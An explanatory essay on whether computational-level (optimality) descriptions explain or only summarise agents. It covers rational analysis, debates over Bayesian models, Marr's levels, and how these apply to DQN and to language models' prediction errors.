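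This theorem does not always hold for systems with limited memory. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Given his memory, his best policy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. But McGregor and colleagues show that no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits this policy.

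McGregor and colleagues' framework also leaves out the failures of computation that reveal an agent's limits. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but in the framework these are the same belief. The framework identifies which attributions are permissible but doesn't rank them. The claim that a system believes it must do exactly what it does or lose everything is as permissible as any other. They doubt that such a claim would ever be a useful explanation, and suspect that a theory of bounded rationality could show why.

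## Does a computational-level description explain an agent or only summarise it?

Suppose we have good independent evidence of what an agent wants, and we find that its choices maximise expected utility. This finding might still only summarise what the agent does, just as "a train leaves every ten minutes" summarises a timetable.

A computational-level description could do more than summarise an agent's choices. It might predict choices we haven't yet seen, explain why the agent has its policy, or narrow down the mechanism that produces its choices. We need different evidence to show that it does each of these.

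Two pigeons can each peck key A, which always gives 5 grains, or key B, which gives 6 grains with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. One pigeon tries both keys for a while and settles on the one that has given more grains on average. The other stays with a key until it gives nothing, and then switches. Both end up pecking A every time, which maximises their expected number of grains.

Van Rooij and colleagues point out that many functions fit any limited set of observed behaviour, and only one of them generalises correctly. "It maximises expected grains", "it avoids risk" and "it pecks A" all fit these pigeons' behaviour until we offer them a choice where the risky key gives more grains on average.

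To explain why a pigeon pecks A, we need evidence that it does so *because* pecking A is optimal, not just that pecking A is optimal. Van Rooij and colleagues take this point from the philosopher David Danks. If B had given 9 grains instead of 6, the pigeon that compares averages would have settled on B, but the pigeon that switches would still have ended up on A, because A never fails. The switching pigeon therefore does what is best only by coincidence. We could discover this by training similar birds with other payoffs, but not by watching the trained birds peck A.

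The description also leaves much of the mechanism open. The pigeon that compares averages might remember the last 20 payoffs from each key, or keep only a running average for each key and adjust it as it pecks. To find out which, we could change the payoffs and see how quickly its choices change, or look inside its brain. But if its choices depend on both the size and the frequency of the payoffs, something in the pigeon must register both.

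### Anderson's six steps

Psychologists rarely know how a person's policy arose, so John Anderson proposed assuming that the mind makes behaviour as well adapted as possible. He called this the *principle of rationality*. A researcher who accepts it can ignore any function that fits the data but wouldn't be optimal.

His method, rational analysis, has six steps. Suppose a psychologist wants to explain when people forget facts they have stopped using.

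1. *Goal.* People want to recall facts they need without wasting effort on the others.
2. *Environment.* If someone last needed a fact *t* days ago, the probability that she needs it today is 1/(2*t*).
3. *Computational limitations.* Searching memory for a fact takes effort worth 1 unit of utility, and finding one she needs is worth 10.
4. *Optimisation.* The search is worthwhile if 10/(2*t*) is at least 1, so she should be able to recall facts for five days.
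5. *Data.* The psychologist checks how long people actually remember such facts.
6. *Iteration.* If the prediction fails, he revises his assumptions and repeats the process.

The function derived in the fourth step describes what memory does. The claim that memory does this because it is optimal is a further hypothesis, and van Rooij and colleagues complain that researchers seldom make the difference explicit. People might forget facts after five days because of how brain cells store information, regardless of the benefits. The function would then still describe forgetting correctly, even though the hypothesis about why people forget would be false.

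### Fitting the optimum afterwards

Suppose people turn out to remember the facts for ten days. The psychologist can make ten days optimal by doubling the benefit of recalling a fact, by halving the effort of searching, or by assuming that people need old facts twice as often. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, objects that researchers often assume rationality instead of testing it, and that they can keep revising the goal and environment until the optimal behaviour matches the data.

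Much of this dispute concerns Bayesian models, which treat thinking as reasoning with probabilities. According to Cooper and Peebles, the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis call many of these models "just-so" theories, like Kipling's stories about how animals got their features. Jones and Love's *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) compares attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. Love adds that such attempts discard evidence such as response times, brain scans and much of what psychologists know about child development, which could rule out some of the theories.

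In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues reply that nobody holds the view being criticised. They say that Bayesian researchers care about algorithms, representations and ultimately neural circuits, consider the structure of the environment, and compare rival models rigorously. If so, both sides agree that optimality alone isn't a full explanation. But some researchers have deliberately set mechanisms aside. Cooper and Peebles cite a Bayesian account of word learning by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, who wanted to explain in functional terms how people generalise from examples, without describing the psychological processes precisely.

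To answer the charge that he fitted his assumptions to the data, the psychologist in our example could count how often people actually need old facts. He could then compare groups that need them at different rates. If one group needs old facts half as often as another, its members should forget them in half the time. This result would support Danks's stronger claim, because it would suggest that the benefits of remembering affect how long people remember.

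An appeal to evolution isn't enough to support that claim. As Love points out, natural selection modifies existing organisms instead of designing new ones, and every intermediate form has to reproduce. The energy and time a mechanism uses also matter, but rational analyses typically leave them out. Resource-rational analysis does include them, but Isaac Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, objects that it may justify a pattern of behaviour without explaining how people develop it. He recommends also studying how people come to represent a problem one way rather than another, since this affects which procedures are efficient.

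### Was Marr's top level about optimality?

Love says that researchers have repurposed the computational level, which now usually means the optimal mapping from inputs to outputs. Marr instead asked why a function was appropriate for a task. Cooper and Peebles also note that he was more interested in the functions of an agent's parts, such as the retina, than in the problem facing the whole agent.

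Marr thought the retina computes a quantity that shows where the brightness of an image changes sharply. This is useful for seeing because the edges of objects usually produce sharp changes in brightness. The explanation relies on a fact about the world, and it would be correct even if some other retina could do better. The philosopher Oron Shagrir has argued that, for Marr, explaining why a system computes what it does means showing that relations among its cells match relations among the things they represent.

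On this reading, we can know why a function suits a task without knowing why an agent computes it. The rules of fair billing show that addition suits a shop, but a cash register adds because its manufacturer wanted to sell it to shopkeepers. The axioms of expected utility theory may show that maximising expected utility is appropriate for anyone who accepts them, but they can't explain how a pigeon came to do it.

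### Three models of the same diagnoses

Cooper and Peebles describe an experiment in which an optimal model and two mechanistic models fitted the same data. In 2003, Cooper, Peter Yule and John Fox asked people to diagnose virtual patients. Before naming the disease, participants could ask whether a patient had symptoms such as a headache or a temperature. At first they could only guess, but they gradually learned from feedback which symptoms were more likely with which diseases. The researchers encouraged them to ask about as few symptoms as possible.

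The researchers compared three kinds of model, all of which reproduced the main features of people's behaviour once they had added suitable imperfections:

| Model | How it learns or chooses | What the researchers had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Updates probabilities and asks informative questions | Each symptom starts with a probability below 0.5 for each disease, and questions favour confirming evidence |
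| Associationist | Strengthens or weakens links between symptoms and diseases | Links start out strongly negative, and noise makes recent patients count for more |
| Hypothesis testing | Tries to confirm a hypothesis held in working memory | The contents of working memory fade with time |

The Bayesian model is the closest of the three to an optimal one, but it fits only with a bias towards confirming evidence, which an ideal diagnostician wouldn't have. So its success doesn't show that people choose their questions because those questions are optimal.

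An experimenter could try to distinguish the models by adding a long break between patients. This should worsen the performance of a hypothesis tester whose memory fades with time, but not that of the associationist model, in which the noise depends on the number of patients. The experimenter could also tell participants at the start that most symptoms are common. A Bayesian would change her first questions, while the associationist model couldn't use this information until it had data from some patients. The researchers would have to commit to these predictions in advance.

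The Bayesian and associationist models might also both be right. If people approximate Bayesian reasoning by strengthening and weakening links, the Bayesian model describes what they compute and the associationist model describes how. But then the two models should still agree, at least roughly, in new situations.

### Starting from the mechanism

One way to connect the levels is to start with an optimal model and limit its capacity, like the sampling agent that imagines only a few outcomes. Love thinks this can't account for all the ways people fall short of the optimum. Some people do worse because they approach a problem in the wrong way, and extra capacity may not help them. Age, brain injury and disease affect different abilities, so changing the number of samples is unlikely to reproduce all their effects.

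Love would instead start with a model of the algorithm and compare it with both optimal models and the brain. One of his examples is SUSTAIN, a model that learns categories by grouping similar items into clusters. In one experiment, people learned to sort items by a rule with a few exceptions. Love and his collaborators fitted SUSTAIN to the participants' choices, then calculated how strongly the model recognised each item and how much it corrected itself after feedback. Activity in the medial temporal lobes, a region involved in memory, rose and fell with these quantities as the model predicted. A description that gives only the right category for each item has no such quantities to compare with brain activity.

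This is better evidence about mechanisms than choices alone, but it isn't conclusive, because brain activity may follow a model's variables for some other reason. *Representation biases* (2025) mentions researchers who warn that similar representations needn't mean similar computations.

Some philosophers doubt that Marr's levels are separate kinds of explanation. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver regard functional descriptions as *mechanism sketches*, incomplete descriptions of a mechanism that researchers still have to fill in. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a blog post, similarly argues that there are many levels of mechanism. A processor contains an arithmetic unit, which contains logic circuits, which contain logic gates, and at each level we can ask what a part does and how. The post also argues that algorithm and implementation can't be neatly separated, because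 which algorithms a machine can run depends on its parts.

On this view, "it maximises expected utility" is a promising sketch of an agent that calculates, because we can fill in the parts that multiply and add, but a poor sketch of the pigeon that switches keys after getting no reward. Yet even a complete wiring diagram of a cash register wouldn't explain why shopkeepers want a machine that adds. In a comment on the post, Basileios Kroustallis defends Marr on similar grounds, pointing out that Marr's top level includes constraints from the physical world, such as the continuity of objects in space, as well as a specification of what the system does.

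### The objective and the trained system

Machine learning researchers know the objective they trained a system to achieve and can read its code, so they seem not to have to guess its computational-level description. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies Marr's levels to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images.

At the computational level, they describe DQN's goal as choosing actions that maximise reward. They express this with the *Bellman equation*, according to which the value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

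Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + δ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, δ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the next state, *s*′.

At the algorithmic level, DQN uses *Q-learning*, which adjusts its value estimates after every step. Suppose the estimate for an action is 4. The agent takes it, gets a reward of 1, and reaches a state where the best action has an estimated value of 5. If δ is 0.9, the value implied by this step is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the agent raises its estimate, perhaps by a tenth of the difference, to 4.15. Other learning algorithms could serve the same goal. Hamrick and Mohamed assign the neural network and other details of the software to the implementation level, a looser use of the word than Marr's.

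The levels help clarify criticisms of DQN. Some people objected that the program doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. This might be a complaint about its goal, which was to score points and not to learn about objects, or about the kind of network it uses, which may be bad at representing separate objects. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the other. We can also apply all three levels to a part of the program. For example, the goal of DQN's visual network is to represent a scene compactly in a way that doesn't change when things move across the screen.

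However, Davies and Khakzar point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that this analysis of DQN describes how the network learns, but not what the trained network represents or which algorithm it has learned.

Suppose we train a network to choose between A, which pays 5 for certain, and B, which pays a prize with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. During training, the prize is always below 5 or above 8.34. The network could maximise its reward by calculating expected utility or by using the earlier rule of thumb, which picks the option with the highest payoff in the most likely state. We could tell which it had learned only by offering a prize between those values, such as 6. So "maximise reward" correctly describes the training objective whichever function the network has learned.

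The objective and the learned function therefore need separate computational-level descriptions. We can read the objective in the code, but to discover the learned function we have to test the trained network on new problems or look inside it. Davies and Khakzar discuss *probes*, small classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. A probe might test for the exact probability of each state, which the rule of thumb doesn't require. But a powerful probe may learn to compute the property on its own, so its success doesn't always show that the network represents it.

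### Language models at three levels

The training objective can still explain much about the trained system. Ku and colleagues begin their analysis of language models with the task of predicting the next token. They report work by Thomas McCoy and others, who inferred from this objective that models would do better when the right answer was common text, even on tasks where this shouldn't matter. When GPT-4, released in 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. It decoded 51% of simple coded messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

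A good predictor could make such mistakes. Suppose a model can't count the letters in a list exactly, and the evidence it has is three times as likely if there are 29 letters as if there are 30. If 30 appears ten times as often as 29 in similar texts, the odds are 10 to 3 in favour of 30, so the model should predict 30. If the list in fact has 29 letters, this answer is the wrong count but may be the best available prediction, so whether we call it an error depends on which problem we take the model to be solving.

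These findings are evidence that the objective explains the policy, because McCoy and colleagues derived the pattern from the objective and then found it. Researchers could test this explanation more directly by training another model on texts in which 29 is the more common number. This is like training new pigeons with different payoffs, and it is much easier with a small network than with a person.

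Ku and colleagues also compare models' behaviour with the axioms of probability and decision theory. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite didn't reliably add up to 1, and its errors resembled those people make. In choices between gambles, models that wrote out their reasoning first almost always picked the option with the highest expected value. When models didn't write out their reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. The same trained network can therefore be close to or far from an expected value maximiser, depending on its instructions. But writing out their reasoning made models worse at recognising faces and at learning categories with exceptions, tasks that psychologists chose because thinking out loud makes people worse at them too.

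At the algorithmic level, researchers study a model's errors to work out how it processes information. Models that take images as well as text can easily find an object with one distinctive feature, but have more difficulty finding a particular combination of features among many distractors. They also attribute one object's features to another. Ku and colleagues infer that these models process several objects at once, and that objects with shared features interfere with one another.

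At what Ku and colleagues call the implementation level, researchers study artificial neurons and their connections, although these are software and not physical parts. Some have found patterns of activity that correspond to places, dates or the positions of pieces in a board game. To test whether a pattern affects what the model does, they can replace the activity at one point in the network with activity from another run and see whether the output changes. This technique has helped identify *induction heads*, components that let a model learn from examples in its prompt. Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

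A computational-level description can also come from the rules that a network learns to imitate. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that people's behaviour may follow symbolic rules because those rules correctly describe the problem people are solving, while something more like a neural network approximates the solution. Many artificial networks are trained on language, mathematics and computer code, and the paper argues that they behave as they do partly because they approximate these symbolic systems.

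By contrast, *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) criticises the use of language models to explain how people process language. Researchers use a model's *surprisal*, a measure of how improbable a word is in its context, to predict how hard people will find the word to read. The paper argues that this isn't a computational-level theory unless we understand the function the model computes. The two papers are compatible, because we know the rules of arithmetic independently of any network that approximates them. If we can describe a function only as whatever a network computes, it may let us predict reading times, but it doesn't explain what readers are doing or why.
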